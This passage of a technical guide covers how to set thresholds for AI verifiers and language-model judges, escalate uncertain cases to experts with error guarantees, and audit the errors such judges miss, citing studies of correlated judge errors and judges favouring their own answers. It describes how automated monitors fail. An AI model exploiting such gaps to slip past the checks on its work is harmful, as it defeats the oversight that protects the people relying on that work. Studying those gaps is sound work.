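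Both ways of counting are useful. A copy editor would want all of these references flagged, but under the 2026 instructions for area chairs at ICML, a machine-learning conference, they mostly don't count as hallucinated.

Unequal thresholds can also seem unfair, because a lower threshold for statements about one drug means more checks and perhaps longer waits for patients who take it. The lower threshold is easy to defend when errors about that drug do more harm, since a uniform threshold would leave those patients at greater risk. Setting thresholds by who the patients are is much harder to defend. The cost rule doesn't justify it, because the rule gives every group the same threshold when scores are calibrated within each group and the costs and catch rates are the same.

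Using the same threshold for every group can affect groups unequally. Suppose calibrated scores take only two values, 0.01 and 0.20, and the threshold is 0.05. If 10% of statements about group A and 30% of those about group B score 0.20, the verifier flags 8% of the correct statements about group A and 26% of those about group B. To equalise these rates, it would have to pass some statements about group B that have a 20% chance of being wrong, or flag some about group A that have a 1% chance.

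Which of these is fairer depends on how a flag affects the person concerned. An extra check on a prescription protects the patient, so the group with more flags may be better off. An accusation of inventing a citation harms the author, and that harm should be included in c. If the scores are calibrated for only one group, recalibrating them is better than adjusting the threshold, because otherwise the same score would mean different things for different groups.

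### Plotting the scores before tuning

Adjusting a threshold has little effect if few scores lie near it. Kim and colleagues ran eight tools on 1,119 references and compared each tool's F1, the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, at a threshold of 0.5 and at its best possible threshold. For seven of the tools, the best threshold improved F1 by less than 0.35 percentage points, and for three of those it made no difference. The models' stated confidence clustered on a few values, so most changes to the threshold moved few or no references across it. Even these small gains may be overstated, because the researchers chose the best threshold using the same references on which they measured F1.

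The exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose F1 rose from 0.631 to 0.713. But the share of genuine references it wrongly flagged rose from 10% to 34%. These figures imply that its sensitivity increased from 50% to roughly 71%. At a 2% base rate, far below the test set's, the new threshold would cut precision from about 9% to 4% and F1 by about half.

F1 is a poor basis for choosing a threshold because it doesn't account for costs. In the running example, F1 is 0.62 at the high threshold and 0.32 at the low one, but the low threshold is better when a missed error costs as much as 100 reviews and experts can keep up with the reviews.

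Sarmah and colleagues encountered clustering when they tested their procedure. They scored 7,703 answers with three open-source tools that give higher scores to answers more faithful to their source, so answers below the threshold fail. They chose thresholds on four-fifths of the data and tested them on the remaining fifth, repeating this until each fifth had been used for testing.

One method set the threshold at 0.75 for UpTrain, 0.67 for RAGAS and 0.49 for DeepEval so that about 80% of the faithful answers would pass. The thresholds differed even though all three tools ran on the same language model and are described as measuring the same thing, so a threshold that works for one tool may not suit another. When the target rose to 97.5%, all three thresholds dropped to 0, evidently because some faithful answers had scored at or near 0. At that threshold every answer passes, including the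 hallucinated ones.

Before tuning a threshold, it helps to plot the scores of the labelled items, with wrong and correct items in different colours. If the scores are spread out, many thresholds are possible and worth comparing. If they form three spikes, at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, only two thresholds are useful, one in each gap, because all thresholds within a gap flag the same items. A threshold of exactly 0.5 is risky, because whether the program flags scores "above 0.5" or "at or above 0.5" determines whether it flags the whole middle spike. If many wrong items share the lowest score with most of the correct ones, no threshold can separate them, so the verifier itself has to improve.

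Counting votes from several models is one way to get a more finely graded score. Kim and colleagues did this with 12 language models. Flagging a reference when any one model objected caught 99.5% of the false references but wrongly flagged 88% of the genuine ones. Requiring at least seven votes caught 78% and wrongly flagged 19%, and requiring 11 caught 50% and wrongly flagged 5%. Counting votes allowed a choice of thresholds, but it didn't guarantee a better verifier. In a run from September 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 alone caught more false references than the seven-vote rule and wrongly flagged fewer genuine ones.

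## Sending uncertain cases to an expert under a guaranteed error rate

An organisation that can't agree on how much harm a missed error does can instead set a limit on the share of wrong verdicts among those it accepts without expert review, such as 5%. It then looks for the lowest confidence threshold that keeps the verifier within that limit and sends every verdict below the threshold to an expert.

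*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024; presented at ICLR 2025) gives a procedure for finding that threshold. The verifiers in the paper were language models judging which of two texts was better, and a verdict counted as wrong if it differed from the human choice. The procedure works for any verifier that gives a verdict and a confidence.

### Testing thresholds from strict to lax

Experts first label a random sample of cases, and the verifier gives each case a verdict and a confidence. Starting with the strictest threshold, the team counts the verdicts that the threshold would accept and how many of them are wrong. It then calculates an upper bound on the true error rate, which is the highest rate with at least a 5% chance of producing so few wrong verdicts. If the bound is within the error limit, the team tries the next threshold down. Otherwise, it stops and keeps the last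 threshold that met the limit.

The table shows the procedure for 1,000 labelled answers from a parental-leave chatbot, with a limit of 5%.

| Confidence threshold (invented example) | Verdicts accepted | Wrong | Observed error rate | Upper bound | Within 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 0 | 0% | 3.0% | Yes |
| 0.90 | 200 | 3 | 1.5% | 3.8% | Yes |
| 0.80 | 400 | 12 | 3.0% | 4.8% | Yes |
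| 0.70 | 550 | 22 | 4.0% | 5.7% | No, so stop |
| 0.60 | 700 | 24 | 3.4% | 4.8% | Not tested |

The team keeps the threshold at 0.80, which gives 40% coverage. At 0.70 the observed error rate is below 5%, but the sample is too small to rule out a true rate above 5%.

The bound is easiest to calculate when none of the accepted verdicts is wrong. If the true error rate were 5%, the chance of 59 correct verdicts in a row would be 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. So 59 accepted cases without a mistake support the claim "under 5% wrong" at 95% confidence, while 58 would be just too few. Supporting "under 1% wrong" takes 299 such cases, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is also just below 5%. If one verdict is wrong, the required numbers of cases rise to 93 and 473.

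These are numbers of *accepted* cases, so at 40% coverage experts would have to label about 150 cases to get 59 accepted ones, and about 750 to get 299. The strictest threshold must accept at least 59 labelled cases, or the procedure fails at the first step. The team can choose a suitable starting threshold by looking at the verifier's confidence on unlabelled cases.

### Why the order matters

Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low. If a team ran independent tests on 20 thresholds that all broke the limit, and kept any that seemed to meet it, the team would have up to a 64% chance of keeping at least one. Real thresholds share most of their cases, so the true chance is lower, but it can still be well above 5%.

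Testing the thresholds in a fixed order avoids this problem. To end on a threshold that breaks the limit, the procedure must first pass the strictest threshold that breaks it, and that single test wrongly passes at most 5% of the time. The guarantee therefore holds only if the team fixes the list of thresholds before seeing the labels and stops at the first failure. In the table, continuing to 0.60 because its bound looks good would lose the guarantee.

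The alternative is to test thresholds in any order and divide the 5% significance level by the number of tests, as when comparing many prompts. With 20 thresholds, accepting one then requires at least 117 cases without an error, up from 59.

### Estimating a judge's confidence

The procedure works with any confidence score, but a poor score leaves more cases for the expert. The simplest score is the probability the model assigns to its own verdict. Another is the confidence it states as a number when asked. Jung and colleagues found that both overstated how often people would agree with the verdict, so they developed a method called simulated annotators. They show the model five examples of one person's choices and ask for a verdict on the new case, then repeat with examples from four other people. The confidence score is the average probability of the winning verdict, so it is low when the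 simulated people disagree.

With GPT-4 Turbo on one set of chatbot answers, this reduced the expected calibration error from 0.217 to 0.095. With random labels on the examples, the error was still only 0.113, so most of the gain seems to come from prompting the model several times with varied examples rather than from imitating people.

*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) uses a method that needs less computation and also corrects for the judge's bias toward whichever text comes first. It runs the judge twice, with the two texts in opposite orders, and averages the probabilities. If the judge gives text A a 90% chance of being better when A comes first but only 30% when A comes second, the average is 60%. That is close to a coin toss, so the case counts as uncertain even though the first probability was high.

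The table shows how well each score separates right verdicts from wrong ones, measured by the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Confidence score | GPT-4 Turbo (Jung and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-14B (Badshah and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the verdict | 0.642 | 0.704 |
| Confidence the model states | 0.550 | 0.450 |
| Simulated annotators | 0.723 | 0.600 |
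| Average over both orders | not tested | 0.777 |

The columns use different models and test sets, so results can be compared fairly only within a column. In both columns, the model's stated confidence was close to useless. Averaging over both orders did best where it was tested, but it needs access to the model's probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide. It also works only when the verifier compares two items, since a statement checked on its own has no order to reverse.

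### From cheap judges to stronger ones

An uncertain case can go to other models before it goes to a person. Jung and colleagues send each case first to a small model, Mistral-7B, then to GPT-3.5 if Mistral-7B isn't confident enough, and then to GPT-4 Turbo if GPT-3.5 isn't either. If none of the three is confident enough, the system gives no verdict. Each model has its own threshold, tested only on the cases that the earlier models left undecided. The researchers divide the permitted chance of failure among the three models to keep the overall guarantee.

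They tested this by randomly splitting each dataset 1,000 times into labelled cases for setting the thresholds and new cases for checking them. They allowed a 10% chance of failure, so the target should hold in at least 90% of splits.

| Test | Method | Coverage | Splits that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 90% agreement | Chain of three judges | 55.7% | 90.8% |
| Summaries, 90% agreement | GPT-4, observed rate only | 57.7% | 47.5% |
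| Chatbot answers, 85% agreement | Chain of three judges | 63.2% | 91.0% |
| Chatbot answers, 85% agreement | GPT-4, observed rate only | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Chatbot answers, 85% agreement | GPT-4, threshold set to 0.85 | 95.2% | 0.1% |

"Observed rate only" means choosing the lowest threshold whose error rate in the labelled sample was within the limit, without calculating an upper bound on the true error rate. This missed the target about half the time, as we'd expect with no margin for an unlucky sample. The last row shows the result of assuming that a confidence of 0.85 means an 85% chance of being right.

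In the test on chatbot answers, GPT-4 gave only 17.5% of the verdicts, but the chain cost 2.85 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every case, because simulating five annotators takes five prompts per judge. With one simulated annotator, the chain cost 0.66 times as much, and coverage fell only from 63.2% to 60.9%. An organisation should therefore try the version with one simulated annotator first.

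The procedure did less well in a later test. Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, ran it with simulated annotators on four datasets and two chains of newer models, aiming for 85% agreement. Agreement should again have reached the target in at least 90% of splits, but this happened for only two of the eight combinations of dataset and chain. In the worst combination, agreement reached the target in only 37% of splits.

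Jin and colleagues, who propose a rival confidence score, blame the shortfall on higher confidence not always meaning more agreement. This can't be the whole explanation, because the argument for testing in a fixed order doesn't require confidence and agreement to rise together. A score that ranks cases badly should make the procedure stop early and reduce coverage, without breaking the limit. Some splits would also miss the target by chance because the test sets are finite, but that seems unlikely to explain a result as low as 37%. Jin and colleagues' own score did better in every combination but also reached 90% in only two of the eight. Users should therefore check the chosen threshold on held-back cases, even though in theory it should hold.

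### A guarantee that holds on average

The upper bound makes the procedure cautious, which reduces coverage. SCOPE replaces the bound with a simpler rule and picks the lowest confidence threshold at which

wrong verdicts + 1 ≤ limit × accepted verdicts

With a limit of 5%, 20 accepted cases without a mistake are enough, instead of 59. In the chatbot example, the rule would allow the threshold of 0.60, since 24 + 1 is less than 0.05 × 700 = 35. Coverage would be 70% instead of 40%.

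The tradeoff is a weaker guarantee. Jung and colleagues' procedure is meant to keep the error rate within the limit for at least 90% or 95% of the samples a team might label. Badshah and colleagues claim only that the error rate stays within the limit on average over such samples. A team labels only one sample, so its error rate could exceed the limit without the team knowing.

Even a guarantee that holds only on average can't hold for every confidence score. Suppose a judge is wrong 12% of the time and its confidence is unrelated to whether it is right. Any group of verdicts selected by confidence will then also be wrong 12% of the time on average. With an error limit of 10%, the rule should accept nothing, but it will accept some verdicts whenever the ten most confident labelled ones are all right, and there is a 28% chance of that. The rule is safer when the score separates right verdicts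 from wrong ones, so a team should check that it does before relying on the rule.

The method worked as intended in tests with four open models on three sets of paired answers, using a 10% error limit and 1,000 random splits. The average error rate was between 9.7% and 9.9% in every combination. Many individual splits were presumably above the limit, since the averages were so close to it.

Coverage depended on how hard the task was. On the easiest set, where the models were wrong 12% to 24% of the time without any threshold, coverage ranged from 59% to 98%. On the hardest, it was 25% for the smallest model and 54% for the largest. The paper reports up to 2.4 times as much coverage as a baseline that chose the threshold by the observed error rate, but the two methods also used different confidence scores. With the same score, the baseline would always allow at least as much coverage as the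 paper's method, so the gain must come from the better score.

### Looking up evidence before escalating

A judge may be uncertain only because it lacks a fact. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) adds a web search between the first verdict and the expert. If the first verdict isn't confident enough, the software searches for the question, adds the top three results to the prompt and asks the judge again. It accepts the second verdict if that passes a second threshold, and otherwise leaves the case for the expert.

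The researchers tested this on 2,000 factual questions from each of four collections, using half to set the thresholds and half to check them. The table shows coverage when Qwen3-8B, a small model, judged its own answers and at most 20% of accepted verdicts were allowed to be wrong.

| Question set | No search | With search | With search, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 59% | 100% | 93% |
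| PopQA | 3% | 100% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 5% | 74% | 30% |
| NQ-Open | 7% | 82% | 5% |

The 100% figures are less impressive than they look because the judge met the 20% error limit without needing a threshold. With search results, it was right on 84% of TriviaQA and 88% of PopQA, so it could decide every case and stay within the limit.

The last column matters most for the guarantee. The mathematical bound covers a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but in the main results the researchers searched the labelled data for the best pair. With 1,000 labelled cases there can be up to a million pairs. Covering them all means dividing the allowed 5% chance that the guarantee fails by a million. This raises the smallest set of error-free cases needed to show "under 5% wrong" from 59 to 328, and removes most of the coverage on the harder collections. The researchers call this correction very loose,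 since neighbouring pairs accept almost the same cases, and the error rate stayed within the limit on average without it. But the high coverage and the proven guarantee come from different procedures. A team that wants both could test a short list of pairs in an order fixed beforehand.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the evidence, since part of it seems to come from the wording of the second prompt. On HotpotQA, asking the judge to reconsider its verdict raised coverage only from 5% to 7%. Using the second prompt without search results raised coverage to 57%, compared with 74% when the results were included. A team could test the wording of the second prompt before paying for searches.

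Search results also made a judge less certain on 14% to 29% of the questions, typically when the results were only partly relevant or conflicted. These cases go to a person if the uncertainty is still above the second threshold.

### A limit that is too easy when errors are rare

A limit on wrong verdicts is a limit on accuracy, so it has the same weakness as accuracy when most items are correct. In the hypothetical month of 10,000 statements, a verifier that confidently passed everything would nearly meet an "under 5%" guarantee while catching no errors.

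The limit should therefore apply to the statements that the verifier passes and be well below the base rate. At the high threshold on the error score, 150 of the 9,365 passed statements are wrong, or 1.6%. At the low threshold, 50 of 7,650 are wrong, or 0.65%. Only the low threshold would meet a limit of 1%. Because 0.65% is close to that limit, experts would have to label roughly 2,000 of the statements passed at the low threshold for an even chance of showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% are wrong.

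The limit also counts all errors equally, unlike a threshold based on costs. If some errors are much more serious than others, the organisation can set a separate, stricter limit for them.

### Who and what the guarantee covers

The guarantee is an average over accepted cases and doesn't apply to any one patient, client or subgroup. In the chatbot example, 12 of the 400 accepted verdicts are wrong, an overall error rate of 3%. If 40 of the 400 concern part-time staff and 8 of the mistakes are among them, the error rate is 20% for part-time staff and 1.1% for everyone else.

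An organisation can set a separate threshold for each group if it has enough labels in every group. Showing that fewer than 5% of accepted cases are wrong in each of ten groups takes at least 59 labelled accepted cases per group, or 590 in total. If all ten claims must hold together with 95% confidence, each group needs 104, or 1,040 in total. If the verifier accepts 40% of cases, experts would have to label about 2,600 cases to get that many accepted ones.

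These are minimums because they assume no mistakes. If the verifier's true error rate in a group is 3%, it takes about 300 accepted cases to have an even chance of supporting the claim that the rate is under 5%. Random sampling also finds members of a small group slowly, so the experts should deliberately label extra cases from that group. Separate guarantees are best limited to the few groups where a high error rate would do the most harm.

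The guarantee also assumes that future cases resemble the labelled ones, though two tests suggest that it can hold under mild changes. Jung and colleagues set their thresholds on answers from one group of chatbots and applied them to answers from others. The 85% target still held in 91% of splits, with 55% coverage. Badshah and colleagues repeated their web searches about three months later, when many of the top results had changed, and the average error rate stayed within the limit on both collections they checked.

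Neither test changed the kind of question or the judge. A new policy, a different drafting tool or an updated verifier requires new labels and a new threshold, and the old guarantee does not cover the period before anyone notices the change.

Even when the cases stay the same, the guarantee only covers agreement with the labels, which may be wrong. The labels in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* came mainly from a small language model that compared each answer with a reference answer. When the researchers instead required an exact match with the reference, coverage on NQ-Open with a larger judge fell from 81% to 11% at the same 20% limit, even though the judge's verdicts hadn't changed.

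Labelling mistakes also make strict limits hard to meet. If experts mislabel 3% of cases, a perfect verifier has only a 17% chance of agreeing with them on 59 cases in a row. But if the expert and the verifier share a misconception, the guarantee looks stronger than it is.

### When the expert still gets nearly everything

A strict limit can leave so few accepted verdicts that the verifier saves little work. With a 5% limit, SCOPE's coverage on its hardest set was 2% for the smallest model and 7% for the largest. In the main results of *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, coverage with the same limit never exceeded 21% and was zero for many combinations of model and question set. At 5% coverage, an expert would still have to decide 9,500 of the 10,000 statements in the invented month. All these tests used small or older models, so newer ones may do better.

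The remaining cases are also harder than average. Jung and colleagues asked several people to judge the same pairs of answers. On average, 90% of them agreed with the majority on pairs the system had decided, and 82% on pairs it had left undecided. An organisation that plans expert time from the average length of a review will probably allow too little.

More labels raise coverage, but the gains shrink. In one test on HotpotQA with a 20% limit, coverage was 55% with 200 labelled cases, 70% with 500, 74% with 1,000 and 77% with 1,500. Beyond the first few hundred, a better confidence score may raise coverage more than a tighter bound would. When the researchers trained an add-on to the judge to predict whether its verdicts were right, coverage rose from 4% to 44% on HotpotQA at a 10% limit, and from zero to 71% on PopQA at a 5% limit, but fell from 12% to zero on TriviaQA at a 5% limit. They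 trained the add-on on the same labelled cases they used to set the threshold, and scored each case with a version that hadn't been trained on it.

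## Finding the errors a verifier misses systematically

A verifier can stay within a 5% error limit and still miss every error of one kind. For example, if it never detects that an answer about parental leave omits a required form, its overall error rate may look good while the same mistake reaches employees every month. Its flags don't reveal this systematic failure because the missed errors are all among the items it passed. Finding them requires an audit, which starts with people reading those items.

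### Reading a whole batch

Experts should read every item in a batch, flagged or passed, without seeing the verifier's verdicts. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) describe such an audit of their company's software agent, which takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The agent searches the menu, fills a cart and asks for confirmation before placing an order. The company tests it on computer-generated conversations in English and Mandarin, each with five to nine customer messages. A language model scores each conversation, and an automated gate passes or fails it.

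Analysts read the transcripts along with a record of the agent's actions. In a batch of about 30 conversations, they identified nine recurring error patterns, and the automated checks had caught two of them (22%). In a batch of 100, they confirmed 23 separate defects, but the gate had passed every conversation. These counts are small, so the 95% intervals for the share caught are wide, at 6% to 55% for the first batch and 0% to 14% for the second. The conversation numbers show that the first batch is part of the second, so the gate passed those conversations too. The two patterns that the paper credits to the gate therefore presumably came from the judge's log of low scores.

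The results come from one company's tests of its own product. The test conversations over-represent complicated orders, so the gate would probably catch a larger share of errors in ordinary use. Only one analyst labelled the batch that had 23 defects. When two annotators independently read another 80 conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with only 8 in common. People miss errors too, which is another reason to have at least two readers.

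Readers also report errors that aren't there. In a third batch, reviewers raised 147 suspected problems, and a second review that tried to refute each one confirmed only 85. An organisation should check each suspected error in a similar way before counting it as missed.

The batch must be large enough to contain the errors it is meant to reveal. If one item in 100 has a certain kind of error, a batch of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one, and a batch of 300 has a 95% chance. The experts need to find several examples to show that the error recurs.

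### Sorting the misses

The experts should sort the missed errors by type and by how much context a reader needs to notice them. The table shows some of the errors Zhang and colleagues found. The last column gives the researchers' own rating, not a measured rate.

| Error | What a reader must compare | Category in the judge's instructions | How well the judge catches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply in the wrong language | One reply | Brand voice | Medium |
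| Wrong price or total | One reply and the cart data | Partly covered by "intent" | Low |
| Item in the cart that the customer didn't order | Several turns | None | Low |
| Order placed without clear confirmation, or a clear confirmation ignored | Several turns | None | Very low |
| "Confirm my order" when the agent has lost track of the order | The whole conversation | None | Almost never |

In one test, the customer asks what a flat white costs, how much caffeine it has, and whether it is stronger than a latte, then asks the agent to confirm the order. The order is several messages back, so the last reply alone isn't enough to tell whether the agent confirmed the right order. In another test, a customer mentions a dairy allergy just before confirming, so whether the reply is safe depends on what is already in the cart.

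The next step is to compare the types of error with the verifier's categories. The coffee agent's judge had categories only for intent, brand voice and personalisation. Of the 30 recurring patterns that the analysts found across all batches, 15 had no category because they concerned the state of the order, rules such as the confirmation step, recovery from misunderstandings, or safety. An organisation can make this comparison without running the verifier again.

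Sorting errors by type can also show what a verifier lacks. In Kim and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.1 caught 84% of false references, including every one with an invented venue or placeholder authors. Like nearly all the models tested, it did worst on references that listed another paper's authors and those whose titles differed from a real one by a word or two. Catching either kind requires exact knowledge of the publication record, which a database can supply more reliably than a model's memory.

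### Planting known errors

Reviewers have to read many passed items to find each missed error. In the invented example, a sample of 300 statements passed at the low threshold would contain about two errors. The team can get more evidence about each type of error by planting errors, which means changing correct items in known ways and mixing them into the batch. Someone must keep a list of the planted errors and remove them before the work reaches a patient or a court.

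Planting errors to test a verifier is a method from software testing, where programmers insert faults to see whether their tests detect them. *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026) traces the method to 1978 and cites a study in which detection of planted faults correlated with detection of real ones. The paper also warns that catching planted errors doesn't show whether the verifier's other findings are right.

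A test that uses planted faults also needs unaltered items, to show how often the verifier flags sound work. In *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026), a language model judge flagged 87% of planted faults but also 53% of sound items. A set of formal tests flagged only 48% of the faults and none of the sound items. Leaving out the planted faults that were harmless or undetectable by design raised the formal tests' detection rate to 58%. An expert should therefore confirm that each planted change makes the item wrong.

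Planted errors should also resemble real ones. Kim and colleagues found that false references that occur in practice usually have several defects at once, whereas those made by altering a genuine reference rarely do. Several defects give a verifier more chances to detect a problem, so a test that plants one defect per reference could underestimate how many real errors the verifier would catch. Planting only obvious mistakes would overestimate that number.

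### Changing the wording but not the meaning

Another test is to edit an item without changing its meaning, for example by rewording a sentence or adding filler, and check that the verdict stays the same. The verdict should change after a small edit that does alter the meaning, such as replacing "at least 12 months" with "more than 12 months" when the policy includes employees with exactly 12 months.

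It is worth testing whether a verifier favors long answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight language models answer 620 questions from doctors, then had each model rank all eight answers to every question without knowing which model wrote them. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.3 places better. Longer answers may be more complete, but adding filler to an answer would show whether length alone improves its score. The paper cites an experiment in which some judges gave long answers high scores even when the answers were paired with unrelated questions.

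As with reworded prompts, the team needs to run the original items twice to see how many verdicts change without any edit. In a spot check by Rao and Callison-Burch, two identical runs of GPT-5.6 Luna gave the same verdict on only 71 of 82 items. If 20 of 100 verdicts change after an edit and 13 change in an identical rerun, the edit may account for only about seven of the changes, and 100 items are too few to be sure even of that.

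### Splitting results by subgroup

Because a good average can hide a failure in one group, the team should calculate sensitivity and the false-positive rate for each language, document type or patient group that matters. As described earlier, GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged far more genuine references among recent papers than among older ones. In the same comparison, the false-positive rates of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 changed by less than one percentage point, although Kim and colleagues couldn't rule out that those models had seen the recent papers in training. Because models can differ in this way, a subgroup test of one model is little evidence of how its replacement will perform.

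The worst of many subgroups looks worse than it is, just as the best of many prompts looks better than it is. Suppose a team divides the 500 wrong statements in the invented example into 20 equal groups, and the verifier's true sensitivity is 70% in all of them. With only 25 wrong statements per group, the worst group's measured sensitivity will average about 53%. A team that looks only at that group would probably try to fix a problem that doesn't exist.

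One remedy is to shuffle the group labels at random and see how large the differences between groups are by chance. Ansari and colleagues did this when they measured how strongly models favoured their own answers in 30 medical specialties. The effect ranged from 0.91 places in radiology to 1.54 in family medicine, and specialty explained 5.7% of the variation between questions. But 30 random groups of the same 620 questions would explain about 4.7% on average (29/619). About 19% of shuffles produced differences at least as large as the real ones, so the study gives no clear evidence that the effect varies by specialty. With only about 20 questions per specialty, it could easily have missed a small difference.

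To find out which groups differ, the team can test each one and apply Holm's correction, a less strict version of the one described for comparing prompts. With 20 groups, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/20, the next below 0.05/19, and so on until one fails. Rao and Callison-Burch used this correction when they compared a classifier with three language models on nine sets of texts. Eight of the 27 differences were significant before the correction, and four were significant after it.

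The team should choose the groups before looking at the results and use a new batch to check any group that looks worse. If the group still looks worse, the team should compare its results with those of other groups for each type of error. The verifier may do badly on that group only because it contains more of the errors that are hard to catch everywhere.

### Following each warning to a person

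The last step of the audit is to check what happens after the verifier detects a problem. At the coffee company, the judge wrote a free-text note about a suspected bug for 125 of 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 described a problem with the confirmation step or the state of the order. The judge had no category for either, and it filed 113 of the 114 under "brand voice".

Even the right category wouldn't have made a difference, because the gate didn't use the judge's scores. It failed a conversation only when the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. In an earlier set of 381 conversations, the gate failed 121, all because the agent didn't respond. It passed all 144 conversations in which the agent responded and the judge noted a problem.

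Zhang and colleagues conclude that the system's main fault was in how it recorded and used what the judge noticed. The evidence that the judge's notes weren't connected to the gate is strong, since it comes from the code and logs. How often the judge was right is less clear, because the paper doesn't compare the notes with the defects people confirmed. The judge wrote notes on 57% of conversations, while the two annotators found defects in 19% and 11% of their sample. If that sample is comparable to the conversations the judge saw, many of the notes were false alarms, and connecting them all to the gate would fail too many good conversations.

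A team can test the whole path from submission to warning by submitting an item with an obvious planted error to the live system and checking whether a named person receives the warning. It should repeat the test for every category, because warnings for one category may reach a reviewer while those for another go only to a log file.

### When several verifiers share an error

A second or third verifier helps less when it tends to miss the same errors as the first. Three verifiers that each miss 10% of errors will together miss only 0.1% if their misses are independent, but still 10% if they all miss the same ones.

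Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this overlap for language models that chose the better of two answers. A correlation of 0 between two judges' errors means that a mistake by one says nothing about whether the other is wrong, and a correlation of 1 means that they always err on the same items. For n judges with an average correlation of r,

effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

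The errors of ten judges built from small open-weight models had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. They made the same mistakes 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Using models from different companies didn't help much, since the average correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between Google's own models.

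Verifiers can all agree and still be wrong. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine older models how pairs of sentences were logically related. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. People disagree on many of the items, so some answers counted as errors may be reasonable ones that differ from the majority view.

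A different kind of verifier may still fail on the same cases. Rao and Callison-Burch compared language models with two classifiers that return a probability for each permitted answer without writing out any reasoning. On the 84 items where one classifier, Jev, was most confident in a wrong answer, three language models gave the same wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts (96%). The expected rate was about 50%, based on how often the models gave that answer on similar items. For the other classifier, Perplexity's Decider, the rate was 86.5%, compared with an expected 48%.

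The paper's subtitle describes the judges as "wrong in the same places", though some of the labels are debatable. Jev made 72 confident errors on items that several people had rated, and the raters had disagreed among themselves on 62 of them. The judges' shared errors still limit what a second verifier can add. Sending Jev's least confident verdicts to one of the three language models improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even with the threshold chosen on the test data.

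Verifiers may also share errors with the system whose work they check. In Ansari and colleagues' study, each model ranked its own answers higher than the other seven models ranked them, by an average of 1.22 places. The effect ranged from 0.32 places for the smaller of two Qwen models to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the measure compares different judges' rankings of the same answer, writing good answers doesn't by itself make a model appear biased. Showing the judges who wrote each answer reduced the effect by only 0.09 places, so hiding names doesn't remove it. Doctors hadn't finished reviewing the answers, so the study can't show which rankings were right.

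Models can favour their own answers even when the criteria are objective. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested this in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, using yes/no criteria that software could check. On programming problems, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own code as code from unrelated models, although 97% of its verdicts were right overall. A model that misunderstands a problem when writing code may misunderstand it the same way when checking the code. On an instruction-following test, most of the twelve judge models also favoured their own answers, but the effect was statistically clear for only two. A majority vote of five models reduced the bias but did not remove it.

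It therefore makes sense to use a verifier from a different model family than the drafting tool, but this may not be enough. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 AI-written programs, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that wrote the material found 43% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 57%. But this combination did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. Song also couldn't verify the records of the original model's reviews.

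Before paying for a second verifier, a team should run it on the errors the first one missed. Its overall accuracy matters less here than how many of those errors it catches and how many correct items it wrongly flags.

### When a lower threshold does not help

A lower threshold catches more errors only if the missed errors tend to score higher than correct statements. In the invented example, flagging everything below the low threshold would take 191 reviews for each extra error caught, as calculated earlier. If the scores of the 50 missed errors are spread in the same way as those of the correct statements, a smaller reduction takes just as many reviews per error, because choosing statements by score is then no better than choosing them at random. In that case, if preventing an error is worth 100 reviews, no reduction is worthwhile.

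The team can check for this by calculating the area under the ROC curve for one type of error at a time, comparing the scores of items with that error to the scores of correct items. A value near 0.5 means no threshold will separate them. Rao and Callison-Burch found a similar problem with Jev's grading of essays by English learners. The area for Jev's confidence was 0.49, and it was wrong about as often at high confidence as at low, so escalating its least confident verdicts would have been no better than escalating a random selection.

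### Matching the repair to the cause

| What the audit finds | Repair |
|---|---|
| The verifier describes the error but has no category for it | Add the category and make it raise a flag |
| The evidence is outside the text the verifier receives | Supply the missing context, such as earlier messages or the patient's record |
| The check depends on exact facts or arithmetic | Use a database lookup or a calculation |
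| The verifier raises a flag that reaches nobody | Send the flag to someone's work queue |
| The missed errors score higher than correct items but below the threshold | Lower the threshold for that type of error |
| The question needs expert judgement, or the other repairs fail | Send the whole class of items to an expert |

Some errors need more than one repair. Zhang and colleagues propose giving their judge categories for order state, confirmation rules, recovery and safety, and failing conversations that score low in those categories. They predict that this would correct the labels but recover few of the errors that span several turns. For those, they would also show the judge how the cart and the pending order changed between turns. They haven't tested either repair. The first has some support because, as described earlier, Asgari and colleagues caught more errors without rejecting more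 correct reports when they added relevant questions to a prompt.

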